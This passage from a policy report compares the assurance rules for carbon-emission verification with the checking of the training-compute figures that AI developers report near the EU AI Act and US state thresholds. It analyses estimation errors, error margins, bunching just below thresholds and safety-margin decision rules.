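The Commission looked for ways to reduce the cost without changing the level of assurance. A verifier must visit the plant in person in the first year, but in the second it may visit by video or not at all if it knows the plant well, can get all the evidence remotely and finds the risk low enough. It doesn't need an authority's permission for this, as it normally would in the carbon market. Firms from outside the EU can apply for accreditation, and firms already accredited for the carbon market can extend their accreditation to the matching industries. Faced with much the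 same worry about scarce verifiers that American companies had raised, the Commission hoped that these accreditation rules would increase the number of verifiers and lower their costs.

Importers can also use default values, which the Commission sets for each kind of good, instead of verified figures. They need reasonable assurance only if they want to pay based on a factory's own figure. Similarly, when a company's report fails verification in the carbon market, an authority estimates its emissions conservatively. In both cases, a company can't use an unverified low number to reduce its bill.

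### Whether the exact figure explains the level

One explanation is that lawmakers require reasonable assurance where money or a legal duty depends on the exact figure, and accept limited assurance where people only read it. The part about money fits lawmakers' decisions fairly well.

| Scheme | Level of assurance | What depends on the exact tonnage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU carbon market | Reasonable | The number of allowances a company owes |
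| EU carbon border charge | Reasonable where actual emissions are used | The importer's bill |
| EU corporate reports | Limited; planned increase dropped | No payment |
| California, SB 253 | Limited, then reasonable from 2030 | No payment |
| SEC rule of 2024 | Limited, then reasonable by 2033 for the largest companies; never in force | No payment |
| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | No independent verifier required | A duty to report, above 25,000 tonnes |

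The EU's carbon market and its border charge both put a price on each tonne of emissions, and both require reasonable assurance without deferring it to a later year. They are not independent evidence, however, because the European Commission says it modelled the border rules on those of the carbon market, partly for consistency and partly so that verifiers would not have to learn a second system. It might have chosen reasonable assurance for the border charge because the procedures, accreditation bodies and trained staff already existed.

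A price on each tonne makes the higher level easier to justify, as a rough calculation shows. At the illustrative price of €70 an allowance, 930 tonnes are worth about €65,000, which matches the extra fee for reasonable assurance at a large company if dollars and euros are treated as equal. If the deeper check raised the cement works' reported total by 930 tonnes in an average year, less than a quarter of 1% of its emissions, the additional allowances would be worth as much as the additional fee. This comparison slightly favours reasonable assurance, because the fee uses up people's time, whereas the works owed the payment for the allowances anyway. For a corporate report with no price attached, there is no comparable sum to set against the fee.

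California is the clearest exception. SB 253 allows penalties for breaking its reporting rules but does not charge companies by the tonne, so a company that reports 412,000 tonnes owes the state no more than one that reports 390,000. The law still schedules reasonable assurance, as the SEC's rule did for the largest companies. Financial audits are an older example, in which investors are entitled to a positive opinion on a listed company's yearly accounts even though no single payment follows from the profit figure. Evidently, lawmakers sometimes require the higher level because many people will rely on a number they cannot check themselves.

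The two groups differ more sharply in timing. The carbon market and the border charge cannot operate without the exact figure, so their designers could not easily postpone reasonable assurance. The disclosure laws could work without reasonable assurance, and their designers scheduled it for a future year. Of the three such plans, the EU has deleted one, the SEC has suspended another and now wants to withdraw it, and California's is still more than three years from taking effect. This suggests that postponed requirements may be more likely to be dropped, but there are only three cases, and two of them were caught up in broader campaigns against regulation.

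The explanation is weakest for legal duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a reporting programme for individual factories and power stations, most of which must report only if they emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. A plant at 24,900 tonnes has a reason to get its figure right, and perhaps to keep it low. Yet the EPA does not require an independent verifier at either level of assurance. It checks the reports itself, with automated tests and follow-up questions from its staff. In September 2025 it proposed to end the programme for most industries, including cement.

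The EPA's choice to rely on its own checks is defensible because crossing its reporting threshold adds little burden. A plant above the threshold has to measure and report its emissions, which the EPA estimated would cost at most 0.1% of sales in most sectors. The agency also receives similar data from many similar plants, so odd figures tend to be easy to spot. Its checks are weakest when a plant wrongly believes it is below the threshold, because that plant sends in no report to test. A regulator would have less reason to rely on its own checks if crossing its threshold triggered heavier duties and it had few comparable reports to learn from.

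## What a developer claims about training compute near a legal threshold

The EU AI Act puts its regulator in roughly that position. Developers take on heavy duties when they cross the act's compute threshold, but the act does not require an independent verifier to check the compute figure, whether to reasonable or limited assurance.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can check the figure |
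| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | The AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents; with yearly revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | The state attorney general |
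| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | For large developers, a safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | A state oversight office and the attorney general |

The EU figure creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer can contest this presumption by notifying the Commission and arguing, with evidence such as benchmark results, that its model is an exception. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a developer whose model used 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP probably has a better case in late 2026 than it would have had in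 2023. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

A developer has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it should keep monitoring its compute, but it has nothing to file. The regulator may therefore never see a claim that falls just below the threshold, which is also a weakness of the EPA's reporting programme.

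The training compute figure should at least appear in the technical documentation that developers keep for the AI Office. But developers of free, open-source models are exempt from that duty unless their model counts as posing systemic risk. These developers have more to gain from a low figure than their competitors do, because they would also lose the exemption if they crossed the threshold. While they stay below it, they don't have to draw up the document where the AI Office would look for the figure.

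California's law does not require an outside check of the compute figure either, and New York's follows it closely. A regulator also cannot assume that the auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 will check it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary. The standards might cover the systems that log compute, but an audit of controls would not by itself give an opinion on a FLOP count. The six companies include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose leading models are far above the EU threshold anyway.

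### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, notes that giving inaccurate information in reply to a request can itself lead to a fine. A developer below the threshold faces this risk too, and may be stating its compute to someone outside the company for the first time when it replies.

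The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected developers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers whose models met them received additional questions. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail.

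The EU AI Office has limited capacity. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports. Thirty-six people can ask for training logs and recalculate a total, but they would struggle to trace many developers' figures to their source the way an EU ETS verifier does. They also have to test what models can do.

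The AI Office also has outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who has seen the cluster's logs may be the only person who can tell that a claim of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out some of the compute.

### Modifying another company's model

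Many companies take a model that someone else has trained and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

If the company modifying a model doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. (The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP if it can generate text, speech, images or video.) If the company does know the original figure, any error in that figure carries over into its own claim.

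The rule leaves a gap just above the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The modified model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original amount, so on this criterion it is not a provider. The first company is not responsible for training that another company did independently. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have crossed the threshold and had to notify. A verifier therefore needs to establish who did each part of the training and on whose behalf, as well as how much compute it took.

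### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines are the closest thing to criteria for a FLOP count. They do not bind developers or the EU's courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. It wrote them after a public consultation, which would help a verifier argue that they are suitable criteria for an assurance engagement. There is no formal technical standard to use instead. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission has not yet asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

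For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the compute that went into any existing models the developer combined or built on. It also covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, unless the data are publicly accessible. If the developer generated a hundred samples to pick the best ten, it must count the compute for all hundred.

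A developer need not count:

- tests that only measure the model, such as safety evaluations;
- research that improved the model only by teaching its engineers something;
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new model learned;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers;
- operations repeated only to save memory.

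Some of these distinctions are hard to make from the records. Discarded samples count if they were part of a successful effort to build a dataset, but not if the whole effort failed. The cluster's logs would look much the same in both cases, so a verifier would need to know why the developer discarded the data. Oddly, the exception for public data would let a developer lower its total by publishing a synthetic dataset, even though this changes nothing about the model. It is unclear whether the discarded samples would still count if the developer published only the ones it had kept.

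California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a lower total under California's definition than under the EU's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting compute by default and allowing specific exclusions. The Commission's approach is similar, but a list of exclusions has to be updated as training methods change, and most leading companies publish little about their methods.

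The Commission promised to revise the guidelines when necessary. In August 2026 its website still offered the version of July 2025.

### The two formulas

A hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

*C = N × L × H × U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and *U* the utilisation. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model. For many language models, it can be approximated as:

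*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to learn from it.

Utilisation is usually the weakest input to the hardware formula. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, for one another, or for engineers to replace failed parts. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a model for 370,000 chip-hours takes 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. At 40%, the total would be about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

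Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing an architecture-based estimate of training compute by the compute the chips could have performed at full speed. If a developer then puts that percentage into the hardware formula, it gets the same architecture-based estimate back, so the agreement between the two figures is not evidence that either is correct.

A developer can also get the total wrong by using the wrong peak speed. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit, measured its utilisation against the higher peak and then used the lower peak in the calculation would report about half the true total, and the results of the two methods would differ by a factor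 of about two.

The architecture formula has the advantage that a developer knows how large its model is, but it suits only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses about 37 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, if it counts only the parameters used on each token, and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, if it counts all of them.

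The token count, *D*, is easy to get wrong in a similar way, because it includes every pass over the dataset. In one of the Commission's examples, a model is trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so *D* is about 10 trillion. Counting the dataset only once would understate *D* by a factor of 164.

Even for a dense model, the formula omits attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage. Attention takes more computation per token as passages get longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For passages of 8,192 tokens, a calculation from the model's published dimensions adds about 4% for attention if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, and about 8% if it doesn't. The difference doesn't affect Llama's status, because the model is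 already at nearly four times the threshold. But a model calculated at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would stay just under the threshold with 4% added and cross it with 8%.

The omission matters for longer passages. At 131,072 tokens, attention would add about two-thirds to the formula's result for the same model. The Commission restricts the formula to "large" models, but its test is too easy to pass. A model qualifies if its parameters significantly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input, which is only about 83,000 even for a million-token input. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares the length of the input with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. Llama's width is 16,384, so it would fail that test at a million tokens.

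### A run of 4,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,000 H100 chips for 70 days, in 16-bit, and puts utilisation at 40%. Seventy days are 6,048,000 seconds, so the total is:

4,000 × 6,048,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer concludes that its training compute is 4.3% below the EU threshold and that it has nothing to notify. That conclusion depends on how the developer arrived at 40% and on what else it did to produce the model.

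| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Side of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training at 40% utilisation | 9.57 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training at 42% utilisation | 1.005 × 10^25 | Above |
| Training at 42%, where a quarter of the operations were repeats to save memory | 7.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training at 40%, plus only the synthetic tokens it kept | 9.85 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training at 40%, plus all the synthetic tokens it generated | 1.24 × 10^25 | Above |

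The threshold corresponds to a utilisation of 41.8%. A developer that rounded utilisation to the nearest 5% could easily exceed the threshold without knowing it. A little over three more days of training at 40% would also put the model over the threshold, as would a modest amount of fine-tuning after the main run.

The third row shows an error in the other direction. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If they do this throughout the model, about a quarter of the chips' operations are repeats. The Commission excludes these repeats, but a monitoring tool that counts every operation will include them. The developer therefore has to know whether its tool's utilisation figure includes repeats, and a verifier has to ask about it.

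For the last two rows, suppose the developer used an existing model with 70 billion parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens of synthetic text and kept a tenth of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model isn't being trained, so this takes 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12), or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would give 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and leave the total below the threshold. The Commission's rule also counts the discarded tokens, which puts the total well above the threshold. The files for those tokens may no longer exist, and a different team may have generated them on different chips months earlier. Like the diesel generator behind the packing hall at the cement works, they would not show up in even a careful check of the main run's records.

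An architecture-based estimate would not settle whether the training compute exceeds the threshold. If the model is dense, with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the short formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which seems to confirm the developer's first answer. Adding 4% to 8% for attention, as for Llama, brings the main run alone to between 1.00 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The 30% margin

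The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as their best judgment is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.24 × 10^25. A report of anything above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could be within the margin even if the model was over the threshold.

That margin is much looser than the cement works' 5% materiality level. The Commission allows it because developers may have trouble obtaining precise figures, for example when they estimate before training is complete. A wide margin is sensible for a forecast, since nobody knows in advance how often the chips will fail. But the margin stays the same after training ends, when it is harder to defend because the developer has its logs.

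The guidelines leave open whether the margin changes the threshold. It probably does not, because the act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and non-binding guidelines cannot change it. The margin describes how accurate an estimate must be, and a developer that chose the lowest defensible number to stay under the threshold would not be using its best judgment. On a more generous reading, a developer whose model used 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP could report just under 10^25 and comply, which would in effect raise the threshold by almost a third.

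A verifier would still have to decide how to treat an omission within the margin. In the 4,000-chip case, the synthetic data add 29% to the reported figure, just within the permitted 30%. The carbon market's distinction between permitted uncertainty and misstatement would work here. The margin would cover uncertainty over whether utilisation was 40% or 42%, but leaving out 20 trillion tokens would be a misstatement. The Commission has not drawn this distinction, but it expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and a verifier could start from that documentation.

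Developers that notify the Commission report their total training compute to two significant figures, which can obscure small differences near the threshold. For example, 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.005 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25, though only the second is above the threshold. An assurance engagement for a total this close would have to cover the unrounded figure.

### Which developers are near a threshold

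The best-known AI companies passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released the following month, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

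Cost gives a rough idea of who is now close to each threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which a well-funded start-up, a government-backed national project or a large company outside the AI industry could afford. Developers of efficient open models are also close. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold, and a successor of similar size could cross it through longer training or heavy use of synthetic data. Many of these developers will be dealing with a compute threshold for the first time, and they are less likely than the largest companies to have staff dedicated to counting compute.

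A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions. Developers near the American threshold are therefore more likely to be large companies somewhat behind the leaders, or leading companies training their smaller models. A leading company has little reason to understate the compute for a smaller model, because its larger ones already bring it under California's law. A company with a single model at 9.8 × 10^25 has more reason to do so, particularly if its revenue exceeds $500 million, because crossing the threshold would then require it to publish a safety framework.

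The EU group may change. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and many more than that now exceed 10^25. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in February that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a legal act for 2026 that might revise the threshold. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, most of the smaller developers could stop worrying about a few percentage points of utilisation. Companies near the new threshold would face the same figure in the EU, California and New York, but they might still have to count compute differently in each.

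## Choosing an assurance level by distance from the threshold

A regulator can base the level of assurance on how far a developer's reported compute is from a threshold, because a small error changes the developer's duties only near the threshold.

A developer that accepts its model is above the threshold needs no assurance on that point, because a more exact count would not change the duties it has taken on. The figure can still matter for other purposes. For instance, a company that modifies the model needs to know what a third of the original compute is, and a developer contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities may want to show that its model is only just over the threshold. A regulator can decide separately whether those claims need checking.

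A developer that claims to be below the threshold avoids the duties if the regulator believes it. The regulator should first work out whether a plausible error could mean the developer is actually above the threshold.

### The range in which error matters

Suppose a developer reports an amount *R*, and the error could be as large as a share *m* of that amount. The true figure then lies between *R* × (1 − *m*) and *R* × (1 + *m*). Error could put the model on the other side of a threshold *T* if the report falls within this range:

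*T ÷ (1 + m) < R < T ÷ (1 − m)*

| Margin of error | Lowest report that error could carry over 10^25 | Highest report that error could carry under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.43 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The European Commission's guidelines allow the 30% margin. At that margin, a report of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP is outside the range, because adding 30% brings it only to 9.75 × 10^24. The 9.57 × 10^24 from the 4,000-chip example is well inside the range at 30% and just inside it at 5%. For the American thresholds of 10^26, every figure in the table is ten times larger, though an American regulator could choose different margins.

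The upper half of the range rarely matters, since a developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 will normally notify the Commission. It matters if the developer later decides that its first estimate was too high, perhaps because its monitoring tool counted operations that the chips repeated to save memory. The correction may be right, but lowering the figure from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 also removes the developer's duties, so the regulator should treat the new figure like any other claim to be below the threshold.

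For a modified model, the threshold is itself uncertain because it is a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so that the threshold is 8 × 10^24, and another company adds 7.5 × 10^24. If the company knew the original figure exactly and its own count had a standard uncertainty (the typical size of an error) of 15%, the chance that it had crossed the threshold would be about 33%. If the original figure also had a standard uncertainty of 15% and the two errors were independent, the chance would be about 38%. An assurance engagement for this company would have to cover both figures.

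The range covers only errors within the chosen margin, and some mistakes are larger. A developer that confuses a chip's peak speeds for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers can report half the true total, so a model reported at 5 × 10^24 could actually be at the threshold. A claim outside the range may therefore still need some checking, mainly for large mistakes.

### The case for reasonable assurance inside the range

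Within the range, even a small error can change a developer's legal duties, which would make it material under the EU carbon market's definition.

The developer also gains from a low figure and can get one without lying. Suppose it makes three independent estimates, each with a standard uncertainty of 15%, and reports the lowest. On average, the reported figure will be about 13% below the true amount. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore report about 9.6 × 10^24 on average, and could defend the method behind that figure.

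Limited assurance is weak against this kind of selection because a developer can usually give a plausible reason for preferring one method, and the verifier may often accept it. For reasonable assurance, the verifier would need evidence for the inputs and would have more reason to ask what results the other methods gave.

A developer could avoid the cost of the extra work by notifying the Commission and accepting the duties, much as an importer can use default values under the EU's carbon border charge. This option addresses a regulator's possible objection that the work is too much to require of a small company whose model is very probably below the threshold, especially since the benefit is unproven.

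### Whether companies gather just below thresholds

If companies adjust their size or their reports to stay below a threshold, unusually many reported figures should fall just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching, and several studies have looked for it in environmental regulation.

The closest match to the carbon examples comes from California, where facilities that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year are exempt from the state's carbon market. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) compares facilities' reported emissions in 2011, before the market began, with those in 2013. After it began, many more facilities were just below 25,000 tonnes, and the number of facilities dropped sharply at the cutoff. The earlier data show no such pattern. A statistical test for a break at the threshold was significant in 2015,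 2017, 2020 and 2021, but in none of the years before regulation.

New facilities accounted for most of the effect. When Oumarou limited the sample to facilities that existed in 2011, the clustering in 2013 disappeared, and the test was significant only in 2017 and 2021. This is probably because changing equipment at an existing plant is expensive, whereas the operator of a new plant can choose its size and technology with the threshold in mind. AI developers are more like operators of new plants, because they plan each training run afresh and can stop it early.

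Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant becomes a "major source", with stricter standards and more enforcement, if its potential to emit a pollutant reaches a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. Potential to emit is an engineering calculation based on the plant's design, pollution controls and permitted hours. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) used permits for 46,348 facilities in nine states and found substantial bunching just below this threshold. They describe potential to emit as hard but not impossible to manipulate. Their model implies that, random variation aside, no plant would choose a figure between 100 and about 124 tons, because the extra output would not be worth the extra regulation.

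This calculated figure is more like a developer's forecast of its training compute than a measured tonnage is, because the calculation and the forecast both depend on assumptions that the company helps choose. The analogy is limited because the study covers local air pollutants and a factory permit can restrict operations for decades.

Companies also respond to thresholds that trigger only reporting. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power stations before and after the EPA began publishing the emissions of plants above 25,000 tons. Plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7%. Companies that owned plants on both sides of the threshold cut this rate at the reporting plants but raised it by 25% to 56% at the others. This is evidence of shifting emissions between plants rather than bunching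 below the threshold. A developer could similarly divide work between models or companies, so a verifier who looks only at one model's main run might miss part of the total compute.

Bunching does not always appear. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no visible bunching among small firms near a revenue threshold below which they could forgo an audit. Avoiding an audit may not have been worth the trouble of managing revenue, or the firms may have wanted one anyway. Reports bunch below a threshold only if crossing it is burdensome enough, and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk are probably a greater burden on a small developer than an audit is on a small firm.

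In these studies, the cluster of companies just below a threshold does not by itself show whether a company really stayed small or only reported that it did. A developer that stops training at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU duties has followed the law. But the evidence gives a regulator reason to expect more claims just below a compute threshold than chance would produce, and small errors matter most there. This would be hard to test for the EU threshold with official records, because developers below it have nothing to file.

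### What assurance cannot fix

Reasonable assurance doesn't reduce the estimation error that the criteria permit, which is the main objection to relying on it. If the criteria allow an estimate to be wrong by 30%, a developer can follow them exactly and receive a clean opinion on 9.57 × 10^24 FLOP even though the model's actual compute is above the threshold.

The size of this problem depends on how precisely the developer has measured. Suppose the true amount is normally distributed around the reported one, so that it has about a 95% chance of lying within two standard uncertainties of the report. If the 30% margin corresponds to two standard uncertainties, one is 15%, or about 1.44 × 10^24 for a report of 9.57 × 10^24. The threshold is only 0.43 × 10^24 higher, or 0.3 standard uncertainties, so the true amount has about a 38% chance of being above it. With a standard uncertainty of 2.5%,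 the threshold is 1.8 standard uncertainties away and the chance falls to about 4%.

| Reported FLOP | Chance of being above 10^25 if standard uncertainty is 15% | If it is 5% | If it is 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 2% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 8.5 × 10^24 | 12% | 0.02% | Almost none |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 23% | 1% | Almost none |
| 9.57 × 10^24 | 38% | 18% | 4% |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 47% | 42% | 34% |

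Even careful measurement leaves about a one-in-three chance that a developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is wrong about its duties, but at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, better measurement leaves little doubt about them.

These chances cover estimation error only. The developer may also have left something out, such as discarded synthetic data, and assurance can catch this kind of problem. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the developer omitted enough compute to cross the threshold. As in the earlier haulage company example, a limited assurance verifier misses three such omissions out of four, and a reasonable assurance verifier misses one in eight. The next table combines both risks to give the chance that the model is above the threshold even though the developer reported 9.57 × 10^24 and the verifier, if there was one, gave a clean opinion.

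| Check on the claim | Standard uncertainty of 15% | Standard uncertainty of 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assurance | 50% | 23% |
| Limited assurance | 48% | 19% |
| Reasonable assurance | 40% | 7% |

With a loose estimate, reasonable assurance reduces the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to 40%, which would be too little to justify the extra work. With a precise estimate, it reduces the chance from 23% to 7%. Limited assurance helps little in either case. The objection therefore holds for the 30% margin, but it supports asking for a better estimate as well as a thorough check.

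### A safety margin

Engineers' standard practice for measurements near a limit is to fix a decision rule in advance that specifies how to allow for uncertainty when accepting or rejecting a result. The main international guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reprints as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

The simplest rule accepts any measurement on the right side of the limit. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the two parties share the consequences of mistakes. The chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for a result very close to the limit, so the parties usually also agree on a maximum uncertainty. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body, likewise explains why simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule.

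A regulator that accepts any report below 10^25 FLOP and allows an error of up to 30% is applying simple acceptance with a very high maximum uncertainty. Under the alternative, guarded acceptance, it would accept a claim only if the reported compute was below the threshold by a safety margin. A common margin is two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance of accepting a model that is above the threshold to 2.3% if errors are normally distributed.

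With a standard uncertainty of 15%, the highest acceptable report would be about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With 2.5%, it would be about 9.5 × 10^24. These are also the lower ends of the ranges for margins of 30% and 5%, because both calculations find the report at which adding twice the standard uncertainty reaches the threshold. At 2.5%, the developer in the 4,000-chip example would narrowly fail with its report of 9.57 × 10^24. It would need to reduce its standard uncertainty to about 2.2% for the regulator to accept that figure.

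This rule gives developers a reason to measure well. They hold the logs and can improve the estimate, so it is reasonable for them to bear the consequences of a poor one.

The safety margin burdens developers who are telling the truth. A model that actually took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train is below the legal threshold, but a developer that could measure it only to within 15% would fail the test. The developer would then have to produce better evidence or accept duties that the law doesn't impose on it. The Commission could not declare in its guidelines that the duties begin at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could use the safety margin to decide when to accept a claim without further questions.

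A regulator imposing penalties needs a margin in the opposite direction. In the guide's example of guarded rejection, police measure speed with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket. With a limit of 100 km/h, they wait until the radar shows about 107. By the same calculation, a regulator would fine a developer for failing to notify only when its estimate reached about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP if the standard uncertainty were 2.5%, or about 1.86 × 10^25 if it were 15%. If the estimate falls between the acceptance and rejection limits, the regulator lacks strong evidence either way and should ask for a better measurement. Food laboratories similarly follow up a suspicious screening result for a banned steroid with a confirmation test.

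Assurance is still needed alongside the safety margin. OIML assumes that whoever made the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognised. A developer that forgot 20 trillion synthetic tokens will not have made that correction, and no calculation based on its stated uncertainty will reveal the omission. The guide also notes that wrong decisions become more common when many items lie close to the limit. The true chances of being above the threshold will be higher than the table suggests if developers bunch just below it by choosing favourable estimates, and lower if they bunch there because they monitor their compute closely and stop in time. A verifier can find out which a developer did.

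Any cutoff for extra checking may also cause reports to cluster where they just avoid it. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the tax authority audits firms that report profits below a cutoff, and firms with higher profits then report exactly the cutoff. A rule that required reasonable assurance only above 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could similarly produce a suspicious number of reports at 7.6 × 10^24. But a developer whose model was at the threshold would have to understate its compute by 24% to report that figure, which is easier to detect than an understatement of 1%. Lighter checks below the cutoff, with an occasional deep one chosen at random, would make understating riskier.

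### How the AI Assurance Levels compare

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for safety and security audits of the leading AI developers. The levels differ in how long the auditor stays, what it can see and how much it relies on the company's own statements.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence relevant to training compute | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
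| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Records of how the company allocated compute; samples of training logs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of their origin | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
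| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depend on significant investment beginning soon. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They do not specify exactly which systems should have which level.

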